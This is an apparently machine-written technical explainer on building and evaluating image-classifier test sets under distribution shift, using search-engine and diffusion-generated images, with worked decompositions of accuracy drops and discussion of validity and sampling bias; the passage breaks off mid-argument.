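# Testing Image Models on Search-Engine and Diffusion-Generated Images: Building and Judging Test Sets for Domain Shift

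## Background: why test images are searched for or generated

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "teapot" or "ladle". Developers train it on labelled pictures, then test it on other labelled pictures and report its accuracy, the share it gets right. Both sets usually come from the same source. ImageNet, for years the standard collection, has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes and 50,000 more for validation. CIFAR-10 is smaller and takes much less computing to use, with ten classes of pictures only 32 pixels wide.

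Once deployed, a classifier is used on pictures from cameras, countries, seasons and styles that differ from those in its training data. To measure how well it does on them, researchers need a shifted test set, meaning labelled images that differ in some way from the training images. Gathering one by hand is slow, so researchers now commonly collect the results of image searches or generate images with a text-to-image diffusion model, which makes pictures from written descriptions.

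In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to recognise the type of a business, such as a pharmacy, from Google StreetView pictures of its front. All 200,000 training pictures were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with one camera system. The team then tested the classifiers on pictures that differed from these in one respect at a time. Pictures from earlier years or from an older camera made little difference to the error rate. Pictures from France roughly doubled it, whichever training method the team tried, probably because French buildings and shopfronts look different. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between the distributions of training and test pictures distribution shift.

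### What an accuracy score measures

A distribution, here, is a rule for how often each labelled picture turns up. Write P for one such distribution, x for a picture, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. The accuracy of f on P is

A(P) = E[ 1{f(x) = y} ], with (x, y) drawn at random from P.

The term in square brackets is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the expectation E, the long-run average over draws, is just the probability of a right answer. Nobody can compute A(P) directly, because nobody can list every picture in P. A test set of n pictures drawn from P gives an estimate: the number of right answers divided by n. With 10,000 pictures the estimate is a good one. Its 95 per cent confidence interval reaches at most about one percentage point either side, by the reckoning of Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize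 to ImageNet?*

A score on a test set drawn from P does not, by itself, limit how badly a classifier can do on a second distribution, Q, made up of pictures that never occur under P. For any classifier f, we can define another, g, that gives the same label as f to every picture P can produce and a wrong label to every other picture. Then g scores the same as f on any test set drawn from P, however large, but scores zero on Q.

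If the distributions overlap enough that no group of pictures is more than C times as common under Q as under P, the error rate on Q is at most C times the error rate on P, because each mistake counts at most C times as heavily. With C equal to 3, an error rate of 2 per cent on P means at most 6 per cent on Q. Nobody knows C for generated pictures and real photographs, and it may be infinite. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove guarantees of this sort for classifiers trained on generated data, but concede that one can hardly verify the coverage condition in realistic settings.

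Odunlami and colleagues also used 32,200 pictures from four recent generators, made as counterparts to real ImageNet photographs, to build a classifier with an error rate of at most 0.5 per cent on the generated pictures and 99.25 per cent on the real ones. Nobody would train such a classifier by accident. Among the ordinary models they tested, those that did worse on generated images tended to do worse on real ones too. Every constructed test set depends on a correlation of this kind. Researchers have to measure it because no theorem guarantees that it will hold for the models people happen to train.

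### Older shifted test sets

The easiest way to shift a test set is to corrupt the images already in it. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied fifteen types of algorithmic corruption, such as noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation photographs at five levels of severity. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, contains 75 altered versions of the original set. The original labels still apply, and each corrupted image can be compared with its original, so it is clear what caused a drop in accuracy. But ImageNet-C includes only changes that can be made by operating on pixels. Its snow algorithm, for example, can add white flecks to a photograph of a dog but cannot place the dog in a snowdrift.

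Researchers also disagreed about whether results on such pictures carry over to natural variation, the differences that occur among real photographs without deliberate alteration. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site, and found that, at least for blur, results on the artificial kind did track results on the real kind.

Recht and colleagues instead tried to change nothing when they built a new test set for ImageNet. They repeated the original procedure, taking photographs from Flickr with upload dates from a similar period and asking workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to confirm that each picture showed its class. The new test set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 photographs. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original set, and the best model on the original set fell from 82.9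 to 72.2 per cent.

To find the cause they split the accuracy drop into three parts. Write A(S) and A(S′) for the measured accuracy on the old and new test sets, and P and P′ for the distributions behind them. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(P)] + [A(P) − A(P′)] + [A(P′) − A(S′)].

The first bracket is how much years of tuning models on the old test set inflated their scores on it. The last is random variation from sampling the new images, which is about one percentage point with 10,000 images. If tuning explained the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most tuning, but the models with the highest original scores tended to lose slightly less than the others. That leaves the middle bracket, which means the two distributions differ despite the care taken to match them.

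Nobody could say exactly how the new images differ from the original ones, though part of the difference is how often workers picked each image. The team drew three test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, all with correct labels. When they kept the images that workers picked most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original validation set. When they matched the original set's estimated pick rates, it was 12 points lower. A later analysis, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, puts the drop at only 3.6 per cent after correcting for statistical bias in how the test set was built. Re-collection therefore uses real photographs and produces a real drop, but it is hard to learn from it what a model is bad at, because the size of the drop depends on the selection rule and the researchers did not choose what caused it.

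Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) controlled how the images in *ObjectNet* were taken. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes, and a phone interface showed the workers which room, object position and camera angle to use. These were drawn at random from four kinds of room, fifty rotations and three viewpoints, so a chair can appear on its side in a bathroom. They report that classifiers trained on ImageNet dropped in performance by 40 to 45 per cent.

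The method needed 5,982 workers to produce 95,824 photographs, and only 50,000 passed the checks. Nearly a quarter were pictures of a screen, taken by workers who did not have the object. At about a minute and a half per photograph and ten dollars an hour, the wages come to roughly 24,000 dollars, excluding the cost of building the software and checking the images. The method also works only for things that a worker can pick up and turn round at home, which rules out beds, plants and people.

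The meaning of the ObjectNet drop is also disputed. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a critical reanalysis, argues that the classifiers should have received the object alone instead of whole cluttered scenes, so some of the drop may come from having several things in view and not from odd angles. Barbu and colleagues, however, describe their objects as largely centred and unobstructed. Both descriptions probably fit some of the pictures. In either case, staging a photograph controls only the factors named in the instructions.

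Collecting pictures in other styles from the web costs less. ImageNet-R, also from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The team searched mostly on Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", Mechanical Turk workers selected the images that matched, and graduate students checked those that remained. ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the period, misclassified 7.9 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures of those classes and 63.9 per cent of the renditions.

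*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) had introduced ImageNet-Sketch a year earlier. The team searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus each class name with the black-and-white filter on, took 100 results per class and deleted the bad ones by hand, aiming for 50. They filled out classes that ran short with flipped and rotated copies. Searching has this weakness because it finds only what people have drawn or photographed and then posted. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their 200 classes partly by how easy they were to find in art, where strawberries, for example, are easier to find than radiators.

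### From a phrase to a picture

A basic image search engine indexes only the words that accompany each picture on the web (file name, caption, tags and the text of the page around it). Given a query like "sketch of a teapot", it finds the pictures whose words match and ranks them. Modern engines also analyse the pictures themselves, and many let the user filter by colour, but the companies keep their ranking formulas private.

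The text attached to an online image is an unreliable guide to its content. In one public collection of 100 million Flickr photographs, many "titles" are just camera file names, and Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, found that only 15 million had a title or description in natural English. Recht and colleagues likewise report that many Flickr search results were only weakly related to the query, or unrelated. A search also returns the top of a ranked list, not a random sample of matching images, and the list differs between engines. Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023), in *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, got different pictures when they gave different engines the same keyword and colour setting.

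Radford and colleagues used captions to train CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a piece of text into a list of the same length, so that pictures and texts become points in a single space. Each training batch contains N real picture-text pairs, which give N² possible pairings. Training pulls the two points of each real pair together and pushes apart the points of the N² − N false pairings, measuring closeness by the cosine of the angle between them. N was 32,768, so each batch contained more than a billion false pairings.

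Once trained, CLIP can act as a classifier because it can estimate how well any phrase fits any picture. The user writes a phrase for each class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), and the predicted class is the one whose phrase has the point nearest to the picture's. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training examples. In work on constructed test sets, researchers use CLIP as a component of image generators, as a filter that removes bad pictures, and as one of the classifiers under test.

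CLIP was also unusually robust to natural distribution shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this almost entirely to the variety of its training images. When the training images were the same, models that learned from language were no more robust than models that learned from ordinary labels. Whether a test image counts as shifted therefore depends on the model's training set. ImageNet's makers told annotators to leave out paintings and drawings, but collections from the open web contain many of both, so a cartoon lighthouse may be unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet and familiar to one trained on web images.

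A search engine can only return pictures that exist. A diffusion model has no such limit. The idea, in the account of *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, is to learn to run a process of decay backwards. Take a training picture and add a little random noise, again and again, until nothing but noise remains. Mofayezi and Medghalchi (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions*, give the formula for the picture after t steps:

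x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean picture, ε is random noise, and α_t shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t grows, so noise gradually replaces the picture. A network is trained to estimate ε from x_t and t by reducing the squared error of its estimate. To make a new picture, one starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats this for a few dozen to a thousand steps.

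Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computation that diffusion needs enough to make it practical. Their design is the basis of Stable Diffusion, the generator that many of the test sets use. Most of the data in a digital picture encodes detail that the eye barely notices, so they first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers and then reconstructs it. They add and remove noise only in this smaller grid. A text encoder turns the written prompt into vectors, and at every step, cross-attention layers inside the denoising network use those vectors to guide each part of the picture. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder or a copy trained in the same way.

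A diffusion model can generate unlimited test images, because changing the prompt changes the picture and new starting noise gives another picture for the same prompt. However, all of these images come from the distribution the model learned from its captioned training pictures, not from the world.

### What searching and generating promise

Researchers search for or generate test images partly because this can supply many domains, meaning groups of images that share a source or condition, such as red objects found through Google. Sun and colleagues point out that studies of how models perform across many domains have often used collections of only four or six. Their CIFAR-10-Warehouse has 180 domains, most of them from search engines and the rest from Stable Diffusion.

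Diffusion models can generate combinations that are rarely photographed. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) prompt one for images such as a backpack in a wheat field, arguing that web collections are limited to what is already online and that ObjectNet took too much work. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) also control the strength of a change, for example by gradually thickening the snow in a scene. They write that collected images are realistic but hard to produce in large numbers, pixel corruptions are easy to produce but unrealistic, and computer renderings are realistic and adjustable but require a 3D model of every object. They rate their own generated images best on every criterion, though they are not the most neutral judges of their own benchmark. Mofayezi and Medghalchi, who edit ImageNet photographs with a diffusion model, had earlier written that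 the method needs no manual labelling.

A generated picture that looks real to a person may still be easier or harder to classify than a photograph. *GenSyn10* (2026) describes 60,000 pictures in the style of CIFAR-10 from three modern generators. Classifiers trained on the real CIFAR-10 scored up to 96.86 per cent on them, while the best classifier that Recht and colleagues tried on newly collected real CIFAR-10 pictures scored 95.5 per cent. The classifiers differed, so the comparison is loose, but generated pictures evidently need not be harder than real ones. A model may score badly on generated dogs in snow because of the snow, because the generator draws dogs oddly, or because some pictures contain no dog. A good score may mean that the model is robust or that the pictures are too tidy.

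Someone who wants to know how a classifier will do on photographs taken in snow needs its accuracy A(P_real), where P_real is the distribution of those photographs. A search or a prompt delivers snowy pictures from a different distribution, P_made. A(P_made) is easy to estimate, but it is not guaranteed to be close to A(P_real). The question is when a low score on searched or generated pictures is good evidence that the classifier will fail on the real photographs it meets in use.

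## Deciding what the test set is meant to show

A low score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, take this idea from psychological testing, where validity is a property of the inference someone draws from a score. They ask researchers to state the inference first, list the conditions it depends on, look for evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

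Imagine a builder with a set of generated pictures of animals and objects in snow, on which a classifier does badly. The builder may want to claim any of the following:

- The classifier fails on some clear pictures of dogs in snow.
- Snow is what makes it fail.
- Classifier A is more robust to snow than classifier B.
- On a ski resort's cameras, the classifier will be right 70 per cent of the time.
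- A training method improves classifiers across many unfamiliar conditions, snow among them.

### What each claim requires of the images

One picture is enough to show that a failure exists, provided it clearly shows the object and has the right label. It does not matter how the builder found it, how many others were thrown away first, or whether snow in the picture or something else confused the classifier. An out-of-class image, which does not show the object its label names, cannot be used as evidence, because the classifier may have been right to reject the label. But a single failure tells a developer little, since a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy gets one picture in five wrong even on familiar material. Builders usually claim that the classifier fails on most pictures of some describable kind. To support that claim, they need a fair sample of that kind, including the pictures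 the classifier got right.

To show that the snow caused the errors, the builder needs base images from the same source without snow. A confounding shift, an unintended change that arrives together with the intended one, invalidates the comparison. For example, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, found that most of an apparent failure on plates in grass was due to the plates being empty. A slightly waxy look in every generated picture does less harm, because the snowy and snowless pictures share it, unless the waxiness gets worse in snow. The pictures also don't need to be typical of any deployment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), written for experiments on people who use AI, similarly separates what caused a difference among an experiment's own participants, which a sound experiment shows, from whether other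 populations would respond the same way.

A comparison between classifiers A and B can remain valid despite flaws that lower both scores alike. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, and neither classifier's answer ever matches a wrong label, each recorded accuracy is nine tenths of the true one. A five-point lead shrinks to four and a half, but the order stays the same. A flaw that favours one classifier invalidates the comparison. If the builder used CLIP to discard pictures that seemed not to match their labels, the remaining pictures are ones CLIP classifies easily. This gives CLIP an advantage when the builder tests it as a classifier, even if both classifiers see exactly the same pictures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which concerns attempts to provoke bad behaviour from AI systems, makes the general point that using the same procedure on two systems is neither necessary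 nor sufficient for a valid comparison.

The builder also has to say what "more robust" means. Dünkel and colleagues define robustness by the relative accuracy drop from a base distribution. Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent in snow and model B's falls from 75 to 65. A loses 22 per cent of its accuracy and B loses 13, so B is more robust by that definition. But A is still right more often in snow, and most people choosing a classifier for snowy conditions would want A. Dünkel and colleagues also found that the ranking of models can change with the type and strength of the shift, so a test set of pictures with light snow may not show which model is better in a blizzard.

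Predicting accuracy in a particular deployment is much more demanding. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify inferring a model's expected error from its test score, though weaker ones sometimes do. The test pictures must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from the distribution in question, and there must be enough of them. Searched and generated sets fail on the draws, since nobody took them from the deployment. Even the mixture of conditions matters. Write w_k for the share of deployment pictures taken in condition k, and A_k for the accuracy in that condition. Then

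A(P_real) = Σ_k w_k A_k

If a model is 60 per cent accurate in snow and 80 per cent accurate otherwise, it will score 70 per cent on a test set that is half snow, but 79 per cent in a deployment where one picture in twenty has snow. A builder who knows these shares can correct for the difference by reweighting, but that doesn't help if the accuracies A_k differ between generated and real pictures. Source effects, confounding shifts and selection therefore invalidate this claim unless the builder can measure them against real photographs. Label errors are less of a problem if the builder knows how common they are.

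Claims about training methods belong to domain generalization, which studies how to train a model on some domains so that it performs well on domains it has never seen. For these claims, the number of domains matters more than the number of images. Another thousand images of red objects from Google add little evidence that a method works in other domains, and images of red objects from a second search engine are hardly an independent case. The test domains must also be new to the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization does not address pretrained weights, which can leak information about the test domain. This risk is especially high for images found through search, because a model pretrained on the open web may already have learned from the same files.

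Treating the methods unequally is just as damaging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed with seven multi-domain datasets, nine algorithms and explicit rules for choosing which trained model to evaluate. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training pictures, performed as well as the best specialised methods when it was implemented carefully. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the gains reported before this testbed largely to inconsistent evaluation. It adds that the older datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts, and that methods which excelled on synthetic tasks still had large performance gaps on natural ones. So a hundred domains from one generator may be a weaker test than you would expect from their number. Moderate label noise does little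 harm here, provided it affects every method equally.

### Splitting the accuracy drop into steps

The accuracy drop is accuracy on a reference set minus accuracy on a shifted test set. When the reference set consists of real photographs and the test set of selected, constructed images, several changes contribute to that one number. They can be separated by imagining the test set built in stages and writing down the accuracy at each:

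- A_real: accuracy on the real base photographs
- A_base: accuracy on constructed base images, without the intended shift
- A_only: accuracy on constructed images with the intended shift and no other change
- A_shift: accuracy on all the constructed shifted images
- A_sel: accuracy on the shifted images the builder selected
- A_rec: the recorded accuracy on the selected images, wrong labels included

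All but the last count only images with correct labels. The drop is then a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate accuracy appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and so cancels:

A_real − A_rec = (A_real − A_base) + (A_base − A_only) + (A_only − A_shift) + (A_shift − A_sel) + (A_sel − A_rec)

Here is the sum with invented numbers, for a classifier tested on generated snow scenes.

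| Step | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source effect: real base to constructed base | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Intended shift: adding snow | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Confounding shift: changes that came with the snow | 64 | 54 | 10 |
| Selection: keeping the hard images | 54 | 30 | 24 |
| Label error: counting wrong labels as right | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 25 | 55 |

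The last two rows come from counts. The builder generates 1,110 snowy images, of which 1,000 show the right object and 110 do not. The classifier gets 540 of the 1,000 right, or 54 per cent. The builder then keeps only the images that another model misclassified. This leaves 500 of the correctly labelled images, and the classifier gets 150 of those right, or 30 per cent. It also leaves 100 of the 110 mislabelled images, because a model seldom gives the intended label to a picture that does not show the object, so the share of wrong labels rises from 10 to 17 per cent. The classifier matches none of those 100 labels, so its recorded score is 150 out of 600, or 25 per cent.

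A builder who attributes all 55 points to snow exaggerates its effect almost sevenfold. Measuring the drop from the constructed base images to all the shifted images gives 18 points, which is much closer but still includes the confounding shift. Vendrow and colleagues measure the drop this way. Their automatic filter leaves some classes with few or no shifted images, so they count only classes with at least five and compare them with base images of the same classes. Otherwise, a filter that happened to remove the difficult classes would make every model look more robust.

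Source effects can be large. Dünkel and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with no intended shift. A ResNet-50 scored 68 per cent when the prompts used the ordinary class names and 74 per cent when they used new word vectors learned from ImageNet photographs, so the way the builders named the object changed the score by six points.

A step can also be negative. If the generator in the invented example drew unusually tidy objects, accuracy on the constructed base might be 88 per cent instead of 72. Adding snow could then lower accuracy by eight points, back to the 80 per cent measured on real photographs, and someone without base images would conclude that snow had no effect. Label errors occur in the real base too. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label, so a complete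 account would include a label term for both the real and the constructed images.

The size of a step may depend on the order of the steps. In the table, snow causes a drop of 8 points and the confounding shift then causes a drop of 10. If the confounding shift had come first, it might have caused a drop of 14 and snow only 4, because the classifier would already have been failing on many of the pictures that snow would spoil. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) handles this with Shapley values, which assign each shift its average contribution over all possible orders. Snow would get (8 + 4)/2 = 6 points and the confounding shift (10 + 14)/2 = 12, which still add up to 18.

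Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use a telescoping sum to explain why a model does worse on new data. In their example, a model that predicts employment from census records is 70 per cent accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland. They pass from one state to the other through a shared distribution of cases that are common in both, with density proportional to

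p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the densities in the two states. One term of their sum is the loss from meeting more of the hard cases that both states have. Another is the loss from similar people having different employment outcomes in Maryland, and the remaining term is the loss on people of a kind rare or absent in West Virginia. To find the shared cases, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell the two datasets apart and give most weight to the cases it cannot place. This would break down for real and generated pictures if a classifier could always tell them apart, since there would be no shared cases left. Comparing average accuracy on base and shifted images requires no such overlap, but it reveals less about the cause.

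Each step is also a difference between two estimates, so it has the sampling error of both. With 1,000 independent images in each set, the eight-point loss for snow in the table has a 95 per cent margin of about four points either way. An average loss of eight points over ten equally common classes could also mean a loss of eight points in every class, or of eighty in one and none in the others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that starts by searching for subgroups with large losses. Before the search, an expert sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth reporting.

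### Construct validity and external validity

A builder can measure all these steps accurately and still be wrong to call the result "robustness". Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure, and external validity is the degree to which a finding holds in other settings. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that "construct validity" often means the whole argument for interpreting a score in psychological measurement, but is one kind of validity among several in causal inference.

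*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which one can measure directly, from a construct, which one cannot. Accuracy on a ski resort's photographs is a criterion, because somebody could label the photographs and count the model's correct answers. Someone building a test set only for the resort doesn't need a theory of robustness, but does need evidence that scores on the test set predict scores on the resort's photographs.

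General robustness is a construct, so a claim about it needs more support. Models that look robust on the new set should also look robust on other measures, such as real photographs taken in bad weather. The score should also differ from measures of other things, such as accuracy on ordinary pictures. If it ranks models exactly as that accuracy does, it may be measuring the same thing. The test set should also cover the range of shifts in the claim. The 14 shifts that Dünkel and colleagues include are changes of style and weather, so an average over them doesn't cover changes in camera angle or country.

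Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, advise benchmark builders to measure only the target phenomenon and to test separately any other skill the task requires. In generated test sets, base images provide this separate test, since they show how well a classifier recognises generated objects before snow is added. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review could include language-model tests that use images, but not tests of ordinary image classifiers, so those tests may be better or worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same result every time while leaving out much of what it is meant to measure.

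The evidence suggests that model rankings have more external validity than absolute scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka review attempts to carry ImageNet results over to other image collections and find that accuracy often falls sharply while the order of the models mostly stays the same. In one study they cite, 16 ImageNet models kept almost the same order on other classification tasks. But some of this evidence comes from training the same model designs again on new data. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this differs from testing an already trained model on new images, as a shifted test set does. Rankings also transfer less well in some other fields. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of AI agents in which the rank correlations between six benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Test set builders should therefore check whether a ranking holds under the shift they are studying.

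### What "real-world" can mean

"Real-world" may mean that a camera took the picture, that the picture looks as if a camera took it, or that each kind of picture is as common in the test set as it is where the model will be used. Photographs from a search engine are real-world only in the first two senses. Their light and clutter are genuine, but the sample contains only pictures that people posted and the engine ranked highly.

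Building a test set from search results is convenience sampling, the use of whatever data is easy to get. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed relied on convenience sampling entirely and another 27 per cent in part. Their example is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it will do with larger numbers. Search results could have a similar bias if people mostly post pictures in which the object is large and well lit. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that ImageNet also has biases, including those from its English word list and from the favouring of images on which annotators agreed. A drop in accuracy from ImageNet to a searched set is therefore measured between two unrepresentative samples of the web.

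A real photograph may also fail to show the condition the builder asked for. Vendrow and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers pick out the images that showed a given shift, such as snow or night. For each of the five shifts in the study, the workers picked the researchers' generated images more often than images from Bing.

The builder of a generated test set chooses the conditions and can include as many snowy pictures as snowless ones, but none of them are photographs. When Dünkel and colleagues call such images realistic, they can only mean how the pictures look and what changes in them. They can't mean how often such scenes occur, because the builder's prompts determine the proportions. If half the prompts put a backpack in a wheat field, half the pictures will too, however rarely people leave backpacks there.

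The source of an image matters even when a test set is only meant to show that a failure exists. A real photograph found through a search engine shows a scene that occurred at least once, so a classifier that mislabels it has failed on something real. If the classifier mislabels a generated image, the test set's builder still needs a reason to think a camera could produce a similar one.

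## Collecting images from several search engines

CIFAR-10-Warehouse uses the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) but varies the source of the images. To collect the search-engine images, Sun and colleagues searched for each class name on seven websites, setting the site's colour filter to one colour at a time. The images that one site returned for one colour form a domain, so "red objects found through Google" is a single domain covering all ten classes. On four of the sites, they searched again with "cartoon" after the class name.

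| Source | Colour options | Keyword sets | Cartoon sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Bing | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Baidu | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 360 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Sogou | 12 | 12 | none |
| Flickr | 15 | 15 | none |
| Pexels | 20 | 20 | none |
| Total | | 95 | 48 |

The five general search engines supplied 5 × 12 = 60 keyword sets, Flickr and Pexels added 15 + 20 = 35, and the cartoon searches added 4 × 12 = 48. With 37 more from Stable Diffusion, these 143 searched sets make a total of 180, containing 608,691 images. The sets range from 300 to 8,000 images, and most have between 1,000 and 6,000. Among the searches, Flickr supplied the most images (72,432) and Bing's cartoon searches the fewest (14,683).

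Flickr and Pexels are photo sites, not general search engines. Flickr searches cover its members' uploads, while Pexels offers stock photographs taken for others to reuse. The general engines can index pages from both sites, so the seven sources probably overlap. Sun and colleagues call all 143 searched sets real-world data, but 48 of them come from searches for cartoons. Failure on a cartoon ship doesn't show that a classifier fails on photographs, so at most the 95 keyword sets test natural variation.

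The colour filter also changes what the images show. A search for red trucks probably brings up fire engines, and a "blue" bird may be a brown one against the sky. Sun and colleagues observe that pictures of the same class differ in content from one colour to the next. If a classifier does badly on the red trucks, the cause may be their colour or some other difference in the images.

### Cleaning, class balance and licences

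Sun and colleagues removed noisy images by hand and kept a record of the mislabelled ones, which they offer for testing methods that detect label errors. They also blurred faces and number plates by hand. For their main experiments they shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, and they repeated some experiments at 224 × 224. A blurred number plate can hardly affect a classifier's predictions at the smaller size, but it might at the larger one.

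The classes are moderately unbalanced because some objects are easier to find in some colours, whereas CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images per class. This difference can change a classifier's overall accuracy even if its accuracy on each class is the same in both sets. Averaging the per-class accuracies removes this effect, provided that every class has enough images for a usable estimate.

Each picture keeps any licence its source states. For the rest, Sun and colleagues name CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial use with credit, but their footnote links to CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which also requires anyone who shares an altered version to use the same terms. Neither licence gives users much assurance that they may use a picture whose owner is unknown, because a dataset's compilers cannot grant rights that belong to a photographer.

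### What a search result samples

The bias of a ranked search has a simple form. Write p(x | y) for the distribution of pictures x of class y, and let S = 1 when a picture ends up in the test set. By Bayes' rule, the pictures in the set follow

p(x | y, S = 1) = p(x | y) · Pr(S = 1 | x, y) / Pr(S = 1 | y)

A feature that makes a picture more likely to be included becomes proportionally more common in the set. If there are as many front views of cars as side views, but a side view is three times as likely to be included, three quarters of the car pictures in the set will be side views.

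People do much of the selection before anyone types a query, when they take and post pictures. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) noticed that almost all the mugs on Google's image search had their handles on the right. A test set with no left-handled mugs can't be used to check whether a classifier recognises them. Torralba and Efros also compared pictures of cars from five datasets. They found a strong bias towards side views in Caltech-101, whose makers had gathered it through Google and cleaned it by hand, and a bias towards racing cars in ImageNet.

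Stock photography also favours tidy pictures, though it is hard to say how strongly in the Pexels sets. One classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on generated pictures scored about 91 per cent on the Pexels sets and 70 per cent on the Baidu keyword sets. The gap between the sources is large, but the two sites also offer different colours, so it cannot be attributed to stock photography alone.

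The engine's ranking then determines which pictures a builder sees. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes CIFAR-10 as a labelled subset of a much larger collection. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images*, built that collection by searching for about 75,000 English nouns on seven search engines, including Google, Flickr and the now-defunct Altavista. They chose those seven because other engines' results were correlated with theirs. They downloaded 97 million images over eight months.

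To measure how often the images matched the words, they hand-labelled 3,526 images drawn at random from the first 250 results of each engine. Accuracy dropped after the hundredth result and settled at about 44 per cent. Accuracy was higher for specific words than for general ones. About 80 per cent of the images for bird names were correct, compared with 39 per cent for container names.

Search engines have improved since, but the pattern explains why a builder has to clean image sets collected from them. A set of 3,000 images needs about 300 correct ones per class. At 44 per cent accuracy, a builder would have to check nearly 700 results for each class and colour to find that many.

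Like ImageNet, CIFAR-10 is a cleaned sample of search results, so the drop in accuracy from CIFAR-10 to a newly searched set is a difference between two samples of the web, taken roughly fifteen years apart. The samples differ in the search engines, the colour filter, the cleaning and the pictures that were online at the time. Torralba and colleagues had already warned that objects in web images tend to be centred and fairly large. If that is true of both samples, the drop doesn't measure how accuracy changes when the object is small or off to one side.

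### Selecting by caption and selecting by eye

Cleaning images by hand corrects labels, but it can also make the pictures in a class more alike. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tested this by rebuilding ImageNet without looking at any pictures. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images from web pages that the Common Crawl archive saved between 2014 and 2021. An image qualified for a class if its caption contained the class name and was similar enough, as measured by CLIP's text network, to the class's name and dictionary definition. After dropping images that matched several classes, and a few other kinds, they had a dataset of 822,000 images in 915 classes, which they call LAIONet.

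Models trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on LAIONet when all classes counted equally. Weighting each class by its frequency in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

Their explanation is that LAIONet's pictures are more varied. They measured how alike the images of a class are by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors, and in almost two thirds of the classes LAIONet's images were significantly less alike than ImageNet's. The models did worst in those classes. The reason for the difference in variety, they argue, lies in what the selection depends on. If it depends only on the caption t, then

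p(x | t, S = 1) = p(x | t)

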